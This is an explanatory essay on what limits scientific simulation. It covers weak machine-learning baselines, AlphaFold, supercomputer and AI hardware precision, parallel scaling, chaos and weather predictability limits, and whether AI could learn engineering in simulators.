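Some failures don't show up in average errors. Bowen Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that M3GNet and two other general models systematically underestimated the forces on atoms far from their resting positions, because most of the training data came from atoms near rest. A small amount of extra data largely corrected this. In 2022 Xiang Fu and colleagues showed that a model with smaller force errors can give a worse simulation, since rare large errors can make the atoms fly apart. Models that use only nearby atoms as input also leave out the long-range forces between electric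 charges unless their designers add them separately.

### Weak baselines

Claims that a network is thousands of times faster than a simulation need careful checking. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations related to fluid flow better than a standard method. They judged that 60 of the papers (79%) used a weak baseline. They also found evidence that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

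McGreivy and Hakim asked researchers to compare networks with efficient conventional methods, at either equal accuracy or equal running time. A comparison that matches neither can show a large speed-up where none exists. Suppose a network has an error of 5% and the simulation it replaces has an error of 0.01%. With a second-order method in three dimensions, computation is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error, so a coarser simulation with a 5% error would run 250,000 times faster than the original. A network 10,000 times faster than the original would therefore be 25 times slower than the coarser simulation.

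In simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, the gain from adding a neural network depends heavily on the conventional solver it is added to. In 2021 Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google combined a network with a standard second-order solver and reported speed-ups of 40 to 80 times at equal accuracy. A year later a team with some of the same members added a network to a spectral solver, which is much more efficient for smooth flows like these. The gain was far smaller, as the network made the solver two to four times more accurate on the same grid but about twice as slow.

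Practice has improved unevenly since the review. Lara Benitez and colleagues made a fair comparison, testing their network against a specially stabilised solver on the same coarse grids. Batley and colleagues estimated that solving a six-dimensional problem with 100 points per axis takes 10^36 operations, but this assumes elimination on a full matrix. An efficient solver that takes 100 operations per unknown would need 10^14.

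Weather researchers test their networks best, because they compare them with the leading operational models on shared data. Even so, the dispute over record-breaking heat depended on an uneven comparison, although in that case it put the networks at a disadvantage.

### Protein structures: learning from measurements

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of a neural network outperforming simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In principle, a computer could find the shape by simulating the atoms as the chain folds. But each step of the simulation covers only about two femtoseconds, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs about 500 billion steps. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids, on a supercomputer designed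 for the purpose.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids, without simulating the folding. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores designed for machine learning, and predicting the shape of a protein of 384 amino acids can take about a minute. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

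AlphaFold worked partly because biologists had already spent five decades measuring about 170,000 protein structures and putting them in a public archive. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing these sequences gives clues to which parts are in contact. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

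The question also suited a neural network. Most proteins in the archive settle into one stable shape, and the same structural patterns recur across proteins, so a new protein usually resembles something in the training data. Biologists wanted the shape and didn't need to know how the protein folded into it. AlphaFold is much less useful for studying the folding path, the folding speed, or the different shapes a flexible protein moves between. For those, biologists still run simulations, often starting from the structure AlphaFold predicts.

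## What more computing power buys

Biologists who want to simulate a protein folding, and engineers who need a full flow simulation, can also wait for faster computers. Supercomputers keep improving, and the largest AI data centre now does about a thousand times as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer. Much of that extra speed is hard to use for simulation, because AI chips are fastest with numbers stored in very few bits and a simulation has to compute its time steps in order.

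### Supercomputers and AI data centres

The fastest scientific supercomputer is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. It reaches 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of linear equations (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). The leader ten years earlier reached 93 petaflops (TOP500, 2016), so the record rose about 24-fold in a decade, or 37% a year. The combined speed of the 500 supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking rose 29-fold, from 672 petaflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2016) to 19.57 exaflops (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

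By the root formula from the section on refining grids, 24 times as much computing buys the following:

| Problem | Cost exponent | What a decade bought |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional flow on a grid | 4 | A grid 2.2 times finer |
| Direct simulation of turbulence | 3 | A Reynolds number 2.9 times higher |
| Plasma in six dimensions plus time | 7 | A grid 1.6 times finer |
| Density functional theory (DFT), simple versions | 3 | 2.9 times as many electrons |
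| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | 7 | 1.6 times as many electrons |

The record size of DFT simulations of moving atoms followed this rule closely. From 2006 to 2019 the fastest supercomputer became about 550 times faster, according to *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy* (2020). Over the same period the largest such simulation grew from 12,000 outer electrons to 105,000, a factor of nearly 9, which is close to the cube root of 550 (8.2).

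Growth was also faster in that period, at about 62% a year. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Tom's Hardware attributes this to AI data centres taking most of the new hardware.

The largest of these by computing capacity is Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates its capacity at 1.1 million H100s, a common NVIDIA chip. That comes to 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, about 1,000 times LineShine's speed. The record computing capacity for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although errors in the data mean the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

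If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year for ten years, it would increase about 150,000-fold, enough for a three-dimensional flow simulation to use a grid 20 times finer. Electricity would probably run short before then. Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Colossus 2 can already draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). After ten more doublings, that figure would be roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States.

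Colossus 2 has about 22 times the power supply that LineShine needs. The remaining factor of about 45 comes mostly from counting a different kind of arithmetic.

### Why simulations use longer numbers

LineShine's rating counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, whereas Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers. One common 8-bit format has no value between 48 and 52, so it cannot store a temperature of 50 °C exactly.

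Neural networks can tolerate such coarse rounding, but many simulations add up huge numbers of tiny changes. On a 1 mm grid, the copper bar needs time steps of 0.005 seconds. A point at 50 °C that is warming by one degree an hour should therefore warm by 1.4 millionths of a degree per step. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 50 are 3.8 millionths apart, so every new temperature rounds back to 50 and the simulated point never warms up. With 64-bit numbers, the gap is about 500 million times smaller.

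Some new AI chips have very little capacity for 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's B200 does about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the B300, a later version of the same design, does only about 1.3 trillion, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. A data centre with the 8-bit capacity of Colossus 2 would have about 19 exaflops of 64-bit arithmetic if it used only B200s, but about 0.6 exaflops, roughly a quarter of LineShine's speed, if it used only B300s.

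Many simulations can't use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The bar's update rule takes five operations per point. Even if the chip keeps the neighbours' temperatures in on-chip memory, for each point it has to read one 8-byte number from main memory and write another, so it does five operations for every 16 bytes it moves. The table shows the maximum speed at which each of four chips could run the rule.

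| Chip | 64-bit operations per second | Bytes moved per second | Best speed on the bar | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 trillion | 8 trillion | 2.5 trillion | Memory |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 trillion | 8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | Arithmetic |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 trillion | 22 trillion | 6.9 trillion | Memory |
| AMD MI455X | 5 trillion | 23.3 trillion | 5 trillion | Arithmetic |

On this problem, the B200 would use only 6% of its 64-bit arithmetic capacity. Cutting that capacity by 97%, as in the B300, would therefore only halve its speed.

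Supercomputers show the same effect on HPCG, a test whose speed depends mainly on memory. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine ranks first with 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed, and Fugaku is still third with the 16 petaflops it reached in 2020. Since then, the Linpack record has risen fivefold but the HPCG record has risen only 38%, which is enough for a grid 8% finer.

### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

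Programs can compute accurate products from short numbers by using remainders, as in a method called Ozaki II. To multiply 23 by 34, first take the remainders of both numbers after division by 9, 10 and 11, which are 5, 3 and 1 for 23, and 7, 4 and 1 for 34. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 8, 2 and 1. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) with those remainders is the correct product, 782. The remainders multiplied along the way were all single digits. To match 64-bit accuracy, the method multiplies matrices of 8-bit remainders, using up to 16 divisors.

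*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains from emulating 64-bit multiplication depended heavily on matrix size. On a B200, emulation with 16 divisors was 3.5 times faster than ordinary 64-bit multiplication for matrices with 32,768 rows, but ten times slower for matrices with 512 rows. On a B300-type chip, where ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is very slow, another version of emulation was up to 67 times faster. Emulation also roughly tripled the memory needed for the largest matrices, and it lost accuracy when a matrix's entries differed enormously in magnitude.

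The main disagreement is over how much scientific computing benefits from emulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 applications and benchmarks and found that large matrix multiplications dominated only one. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Memory limited most of the programs on AMD's current chip, but of the 131 calculations they plotted, arithmetic would limit about 50 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

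Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, argues that programs can perform many other calculations, including grid updates like the bar's, as small matrix multiplications. If the chip converts the numbers without sending them back to memory, emulation could run as fast as memory allows. Matsuoka makes an exception for three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which on a B300 would still take about five to seven times longer than the memory limit alone would require, unless the hardware changes.

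Both sides have a stake in the answer. Świrydowicz and colleagues work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with fast 64-bit arithmetic, and Matsuoka's institute, RIKEN, is building its next supercomputer with NVIDIA. The AMD team's measurements are the stronger evidence for now, because Matsuoka's speeds come from a model and tests on complete programs are still to come.

Other programs need fewer digits. If the grid causes an error of 1%, calculating to 16 digits may be a waste. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the precision that gives a trustworthy answer for the least time and energy. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes an established method that solves the equations in low precision, uses 64-bit arithmetic to measure how far the answer is from satisfying them,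 and solves again for a correction. If each low-precision solve adds three correct digits, five solves give about 15. The method fails when the equations are so sensitive that the first solve gets no digits right.

Numbers stored in fewer bits also take less time to move. The rocket-exhaust program could use 16 bits for storage. Going from 64 bits to 16 makes a memory-limited simulation at most four times faster, which allows a grid up to 41% finer.

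### Strong and weak scaling

Extra processors can solve the same problem sooner, which is called strong scaling, or a larger problem in the same time, which is called weak scaling. Strong scaling is usually much harder.

Gene Amdahl explained one reason in 1967. If a fraction s of a program's running time can't be divided among processors, then P processors make the program faster by a factor of

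1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

When s is 1%, 100 processors give a speed-up of 50 and 10,000 give 99. No number of processors can give more than 100.

ICON, the Earth-system model, ran 4.5 times faster on ten times as many processors. If Amdahl's law accounts for the whole shortfall, the extra processors did not shorten about 14% of the original running time, and even unlimited processors would make the model only about 7.4 times faster than the original run. At 1.25 km resolution, it would then simulate about 240 days per day, far below the 3,000 its developers want for century-long studies. The real limits are more complicated, but adding more of the same processors is unlikely to be enough to reach that speed.

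Each processor also has to exchange a larger fraction of its data as its share of the grid shrinks. Suppose 1,000 processors divide a grid of a billion cells into cubes. Each cube has a million cells, and the processor has to exchange the roughly 60,000 on its faces with its neighbours at every step. With a million processors, each cube has only 1,000 cells, and 488 of them, nearly half, are on its faces. The messages are also very short, and *Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022) notes that supercomputers handle short messages poorly.

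A wafer-scale chip reduces this problem by putting all the processors and memory on one large piece of silicon. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) reports that a flow program on such a chip from the company Cerebras ran almost ideally with 50 cells per processor. OpenFOAM, a widely used flow program, needed over 15,000 cells per processor on an ordinary cluster. A problem of the same size can therefore use about 300 times as many processors on the chip.

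But the chip can hold only a small problem. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes the current version, which has 900,000 processors and 44 gigabytes of memory. At five 64-bit numbers per point, the memory can hold about a billion points, which is the number used in the direct simulation of a stirred cup of tea.

Weak scaling avoids most of these difficulties because each processor keeps the same amount of work, but the running time still grows as the grid gets finer. With 1,000 times as many processors, a three-dimensional grid can be ten times finer and each step takes as long as before, but a flow simulation needs ten times as many steps. To finish in the original time, the grid can be only 5.6 times finer, and each processor must handle fewer points so that it completes each step 5.6 times faster. The root formula therefore assumes perfect strong scaling.

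### Simulating a millisecond of molecular motion

Extra processors help least when a small system needs a very long simulation. Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms step by step, and atoms vibrate so quickly that it needs femtosecond steps. Some proteins take a millisecond to fold, which requires 10^12 steps, or 11.6 days of computing at a million steps per second. Simulating a full second at that rate would take 32 years.

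At a million steps per second, each step must finish in one microsecond. In that time every processor has to compute forces, move its atoms and exchange their new positions with other processors. A signal travels only about 200 metres through optical cable in a microsecond, and network hardware adds delays, so a large supercomputer can't easily reach this rate however many processors it has.

The table shows how long a millisecond would take at published speeds, with one-femtosecond steps except for Anton 3.

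| Machine | System | Speed | Time for a millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, DFT-type method | Over 100 million atoms | About 1 step per hour | 114 million years |
| One NVIDIA RTX 5090, learned forces | 404,352 atoms | About 480 steps per second | 66 years |
| Cerebras wafer, simple forces | 800,000 atoms | Over 270,000 steps per second | 43 days |
| Anton 3, 512 nodes | 1 million atoms | 100 microseconds per day | 10 days |

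The first speed comes from *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021), which set a record for the number of atoms simulated, not the length of time simulated. The second comes from *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026), which reports 195 million atom updates per second on a single graphics card. A hundred such cards could run a hundred separate simulations, but they could not make a single simulation cover a hundred times as much simulated time.

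In 2024 a team led by Kylee Santos simulated a piece of tantalum on a Cerebras wafer, giving each atom its own processor. The simulation ran 179 times as many steps per second as on the Frontier supercomputer. Cerebras later announced over a million steps per second. These simulations used a simple formula for the forces in a metal, which depend only on nearby atoms. Simulating proteins also requires calculating long-range electrical forces, which takes more communication between processors.

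D. E. Shaw Research designed Anton 3 specifically for molecules like these. Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that the machine is over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. It computes about 580,000 steps per second with the two-femtosecond steps common for proteins. Outside researchers can apply to use a smaller, 64-node version that simulates several million atoms for microseconds of simulated time per day, according to PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*. At five microseconds a day, simulating a millisecond would take more than six months.

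Some methods do divide time among processors. In 2001 Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici proposed parareal, which splits the simulated period into slices. A quick, rough simulation estimates the state at the start of each slice, and an accurate one then runs on all the slices at once. The end of one slice doesn't quite match the start of the next, so the program corrects the starting states and repeats. With 100 slices and five rounds, the speed-up is at most 20-fold, and the time taken by the rough simulation reduces it further. Parareal suits problems like the copper bar, where old errors fade. It works much worse for waves and for chaotic motion, where a small error at the start of a slice can grow before the end.

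Biologists and materials scientists can often use many independent simulations instead of one continuous history. Suppose an atom in a crystal waits a long time before jumping, and is equally likely to jump at any moment. If 100 independent copies of the crystal are simulated at once, the first jump comes 100 times sooner on average. Arthur Voter used this idea in 1998 to spread the waiting time over many processors. The method works well when jumps are rare and the atoms settle quickly after each one, but it can't speed up the jump itself.

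### From computing power to better results

A finer grid or a longer simulation matters only if it improves the result. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in five fields. Its weather data came from NOAA, the US weather agency, and its oil data came from offshore exploration wells drilled by BP.

| Field | Data points | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
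|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Elo is the rating system for players of both games. For weather, the share explained by computing fell to 73% for seven-day forecasts.

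Thompson and colleagues' main finding was that performance rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially. NOAA's three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. On the fitted line, reducing the error by one more degree would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. Another 24-fold increase, matching the last decade's growth, would reduce it by less than half a degree. They conclude that progress in many fields will slow if computing stops getting cheaper.

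Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the units. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so 242 points multiplies them by about four. Chess programs' odds of winning therefore grew as a power law in computing power. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their data, which fit about as well for weather and protein structure, worse for chess and oil, and better for Go. But under either formula, each further improvement takes much more computing power.

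Under these power laws, weather forecast error falls much more slowly with added computing power than grid error does. For a second-order method in three dimensions, ten times the computing power should cut the grid error by 68%, but NOAA's three-day forecast error fell by only 8% for each tenfold increase. NOAA did not use all its extra computing power for finer grids, but the gap also suggests that much of the forecast error came from other sources, such as the starting data and subgrid models.

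These are correlations between things that improved over the same decades. Forecasters also gained satellites and better algorithms, and a fit with computing as its only input can wrongly attribute all of those gains to computing. Thompson and colleagues reply that specialists in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. NOAA, for example, can test the benefit of a future computer by running its current one for twice as long. They also argue that organisations would not have kept paying more for computing if it didn't help. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from computing alone. Better algorithms also mattered in chess, where they cite a study which found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him.

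The oil result is the least certain of the five. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing, but only after allowing for drilling getting harder, which lowered the rate by 14 points a year. BP's computing grew by about 70% a year, which by that estimate raised the rate by 10 points a year. The result therefore depends on separating two large trends that mostly cancel out. The team also planned to study three other companies but dropped them for lack of reliable data.

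Learned models have since made it possible to improve weather forecasts without more computing. The European neural-network ensemble uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based one and is often more accurate. If computing fell in proportion to energy, the line fitted to NOAA's forecasts would have predicted an error about one degree Fahrenheit larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The network avoids this loss of accuracy because it learned from decades of observations and physics-based computation, which are not counted in the energy used per forecast.

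In protein structure, two of the five data points are AlphaFold and its successor. They used more computing than earlier programs, but they also used new network designs and were trained on the public archive of measured structures. Five points are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

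## Why chaos and missing measurements limit prediction even on a fine grid

NOAA's forecasts improved much more slowly than its computers, partly because a faster computer doesn't correct errors in the starting data. Such errors fade in the copper bar, but the atmosphere is chaotic, which means they grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess.

### How far better data extend a forecast

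Suppose errors double every T days. A starting error e grows to e × 2^(t/T) after t days, so it reaches the largest error a user can accept, E, at

t = T × log2(E/e)

Starting data that are r times more accurate therefore extend the forecast by

T × log2(r)

Ten times better data buy 3.3 doubling times and a million times better data buy 20, however fast the computer is.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator, which repeatedly squares the last number and subtracts 1.9. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then 0.82, and so on without ever repeating. Suppose the numbers are an object's position in metres at one-second intervals. If the first measurement is off by one ångström, the forecast is badly wrong after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds, because the error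 doubles about every 1.25 seconds and takes 20 doublings to grow a millionfold.

By contrast, the million-fold increase in computing considered earlier made the grid error of a three-dimensional flow simulation only 1,000 times smaller. If grid errors grow like errors in the data, this extends the forecast by at most ten doubling times, and by much less if errors in the data are the main problem.

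*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that reducing starting errors tenfold would extend useful weather forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Today's limit is about ten days, so the five-day gain implies that errors double about every day and a half.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better data can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors in small motions of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. The formula has no such limit and allows a forecast of any length if the data are good enough.

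Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a model that forecasts storms seven days ahead from perfect observations. Its only error comes from motions too small for its grid. Halving the grid spacing confines the error to smaller motions, but if errors there double twice as fast, the finer grid adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarter days. Even an infinitely fine grid would reach only

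7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

In the cascade described in the section on turbulence, the total time for an error to spread from the smallest eddies to the largest is also finite. For eddies of size l and speed u, u³/l is constant, so the turnover time, l/u, grows as l^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies this time by 0.63. If an error takes about one turnover to spread to eddies twice as large, the total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or 2.7, times as long as the last step.

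The total is finite only because small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the atmosphere, this is true only of eddies smaller than about 400 km. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe energy measurements which imply that larger motions all turn over in about the same time. Lorenz's model also combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern typical of three-dimensional turbulence, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this the primary objection to it. His argument is not a theorem, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have the property it describes.

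Strictly, the series stops at the smallest eddies, which are about a millimetre across in air. Below that size the first formula applies again, but errors double in about a second. Data ten times as accurate would therefore extend the forecast by only a few seconds.

### Estimates of the limit for weather

The first four estimates in the table come from Vonich and Hakim's summary of earlier work, and the last is from Selz and Craig.

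| Year | Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Five-day doubling time in an early global model | About 2 weeks |
| 2015 | Averages over many forecasts | About 23 days |
| 2018–2020 | Nearly identical pairs of runs in models fine enough for large storms | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| 2019 | Tenfold smaller starting errors | About 15 days in middle latitudes |
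| 2026 | The ICON weather model, with starting errors cut up to 1,000-fold | 12–13 days |

The limits differ partly because each study used its own threshold for when a forecast stops being useful. Selz and Craig set theirs at the point where the variance between forecasts reached a quarter of its final level.

Their experiment shows Lorenz's effect. Cutting the starting errors 1,000-fold makes their variance a million times smaller. If the variance had then doubled about once a day, its normal rate, this would have added 20 days to the forecast. But in a run on a 2.5 km grid, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly around storms and heavy rain, and this growth used up most of the advantage. In longer runs on coarser grids, the gains began to shrink once starting errors fell below about a tenth of today's. Above that level, better data extend forecasts about as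 much as the simple formula predicts.

### How errors grow in AI weather models

AI weather models, which now rival physics-based forecasts, reopened the question because most of them lack this fast early growth. Selz and Craig gave six of them the same tiny starting differences as ICON. In some, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew at the same slow rate however small they started. If the atmosphere behaved like that, better data could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others, including GraphCast, showed faster early growth, but it had little to do with where rain was falling. Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, which disappeared in two of the models when they were run on CPUs instead of GPUs.

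Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models designed to produce ensembles and concluded that they also struggle to reproduce the fast early error growth. The evidence is weaker for three of them because, at a scale of about 400 km, their errors were already as large as they could get in the first output, as in the physics-based ensemble. The error variance of the fourth, NeuralGCM, started more than ten times lower and never caught up. Both studies used a single starting date, in June 2021.

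*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on larger ones without simulating how their errors grow. The team tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on the complete data reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals.

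Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps had useful skill for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had useful skill for only two days, though its errors grew more like those of a physics-based model. However, the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add its own error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

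Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A physics-based simulation fails at this almost immediately. The copper bar's heat equation, for example, magnifies every small bump in temperature when run backwards, instead of smoothing it out. Yet one network could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days back and predict it 9.1 days ahead. This suggests that the networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so the growth of errors in them is weak evidence of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

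### Useful skill at 27 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit differently. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. Fitting 14 days of weather this way cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases they fitted 32 days, and forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

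Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the following weeks' weather. Vonich and Hakim argue that if the two-week limit were real, no starting data should produce a good forecast for so long. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought.

GraphCast's own error growth suggests another explanation. After a brief initial decay, its errors double about once a day, so guiding a forecast for 32 days could require starting data accurate to about one part in four billion (2^32), far beyond the precision of any weather instrument. The team also found that 32-bit numbers were not precise enough for fits much longer than 14 days and switched to 64-bit ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

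The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting data to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by about as much. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting data only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the method may separate errors in the data from errors in the model.

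Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and they are probably right, since those models at least include the storms where the fast error growth begins. A good next test would be to run one of those models from the adjusted starting data. The best estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted is still about two weeks.

### What chaos leaves predictable

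Chaos affects averages and ranges much less than it affects the exact state at a given moment. For example, even a poor first measurement is enough to predict that the squaring rule above will always produce numbers between −2 and 2.

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate models predict how such averages respond to a change in conditions, such as more carbon dioxide. Lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, give the simple example of a set of equations for a fluid heated from below. The strength of the heating determines whether the flow is steady, periodic or chaotic, so the type of flow can be predicted without predicting its details. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models trained on coarse output from climate simulations can closely reproduce their main statistics,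 despite unrealistic error growth.

An engineer who wants a wing's mean lift doesn't need to know where each eddy will be either. Averaging over a simulation 100 times longer gives one more correct digit of the mean, as with random sampling. The poor predictions near stall described earlier come mainly from coarse grids and faulty turbulence models, not from chaos.

People can also steer many unstable systems. A metre-long stick balanced on its end doubles its tilt about every 0.18 seconds. Even if it starts only a billionth of a degree from vertical, it falls over in about seven seconds. But a machine that measures the tilt 100 times per second and moves the base can keep the stick upright indefinitely, because it only has to predict a fraction of a second ahead.

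*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. It bases this on chaos and on the diminishing returns of searching further ahead in chess. The conclusion is reasonable for long forecasts of a chaotic system that nobody can influence. But the argument leaves out the possibility of influencing the system, and engineers can often choose designs that don't depend on a long forecast.

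### Unknown inputs

A system with no chaos at all can still be unpredictable if nobody has measured what it is made of:

- **Impurities.** Pure silicon at room temperature has about 10^10 free electrons per cubic centimetre. Replacing one atom in a million with phosphorus raises this to about 5 × 10^16, so a simulation of "silicon" can be wrong about how well a sample conducts by a factor of millions.
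- **Flaws.** The stress that breaks a piece of glass falls as the square root of the length of its longest crack. A crack of 40 micrometres instead of 10 halves the strength, though both are hard to see.
- **Rate constants in a cell.** Suppose the amount of a protein depends on the product of ten reaction rates, each known to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine (2^√10).

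A finer grid doesn't provide any of these numbers. Quantum chemistry can estimate some reaction rates, although small errors in the energy barrier cause large errors in the rate. But the cracks in a particular piece of glass depend on how it was made and handled, so someone has to inspect the piece or design for the worst crack it is likely to have.

### Can an AI learn engineering inside a simulator?

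Chess programs such as AlphaZero became much better than any human by playing against themselves. Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, suggested that an AI could master many real-world problems in a similar way. King argued that physics, like chess, is a set of fairly simple deterministic rules, only with many more possible moves, so an AI could simulate the world and train on the results.

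In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that training in simulation works for some simple mechanical tasks, such as when OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a real Rubik's Cube. But Lee thinks it gets much harder as tasks become more complex. By 2021, Waymo's driving software had covered 20 billion simulated miles and 20 million real ones. Waymo used the real miles to check and improve the simulator. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still struggled with situations that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic.

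Lee's main example is an AI that designs rockets by launching them in a simulator. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders have to decide what to leave out. To do that safely, they need to know how rockets fail. If they already know that fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course, they can prevent it in the real rocket. If they don't know, they are likely to leave it out of the simulator. An AI that succeeds in the simulator may therefore have solved an easier problem than designing a real rocket, unlike a chess program, which plays the real game.

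This is a good argument, but it goes too far in one respect. A simulator has to contain the physics that causes a failure, not a description of the failure. If it simulates the fuel as a moving liquid, sloshing will appear even if nobody thought of it. A more detailed simulator can therefore reveal new failures that follow from known physics, but not those that depend on a process somebody left out or a property nobody measured.

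### Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule is a useful test of both views. Its engineers relied heavily on simulation, and the capsule has now flown around the Moon twice. NASA slides list the sources for Orion's aerodynamic and heating predictions, which include 11 simulation codes, ground tests, and data from Apollo and Space Shuttle flights. The engineers usually combined at least two sources to check each prediction.

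Artemis I, the Artemis program's first lunar flight, flew without a crew in late 2022. Its heat shield, which is supposed to char during re-entry, unexpectedly lost large chunks of charred material. The NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes other surprises. Bolts between the capsule and its service module had melted and eroded, leaving a gap that let in more heat. The power system also had 24 anomalies, which NASA traced to radiation.

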